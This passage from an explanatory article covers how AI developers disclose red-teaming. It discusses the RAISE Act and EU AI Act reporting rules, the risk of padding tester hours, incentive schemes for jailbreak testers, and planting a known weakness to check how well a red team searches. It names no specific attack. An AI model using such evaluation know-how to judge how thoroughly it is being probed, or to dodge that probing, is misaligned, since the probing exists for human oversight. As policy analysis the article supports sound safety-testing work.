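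New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026. These documents would not necessarily show how thoroughly a red team had searched, because a framework describes how a developer intends to manage risks and an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong.

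The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the details in the rewritten claim. Companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, must carry out and document adversarial testing. Their technical documentation must include a detailed description of how they arranged any internal or external red teaming. But they provide this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, so the public may never see it.

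### Would developers start buying hours?

Publishing the number of hours spent on testing could encourage developers to pay for time instead of results. A company might hire 100 beginners for 50 hours each and announce that 5,000 hours of testing found nothing serious. That would look better than 200 hours in which experts found four dangerous jailbreaks, although the experts' work would be far more useful.

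Publishing only findings gives developers a reason to test less, because a developer that barely tests its model will have none to report. Reporting the hours spent testing helps readers distinguish a long search from a short one, but only if they also know who did the testing and what the testers stood to gain.

Clymer and colleagues recognise that testers may not try hard, because employees may not want to delay a release and contractors may get bored. Their imaginary developer pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, pays bounty participants only for success, and drops contractors who do much worse than the others. That could mean dropping someone who is 80 hours into a 100-hour attack and has no results yet. Bonuses could also draw testers towards easy successes unless the developer pays more for severe or universal jailbreaks.

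A developer could check how well its testers find weaknesses by giving them a version of the system with a known one, without telling them about it. If most of them found it within 20 hours, their failure to find anything in the real version would be more convincing. If they missed it after 5,000 hours of work, readers would know to disregard the total hours. The planted weakness would have to be about as hard to find as the ones the developer fears, because even a careless team would notice an obvious one.
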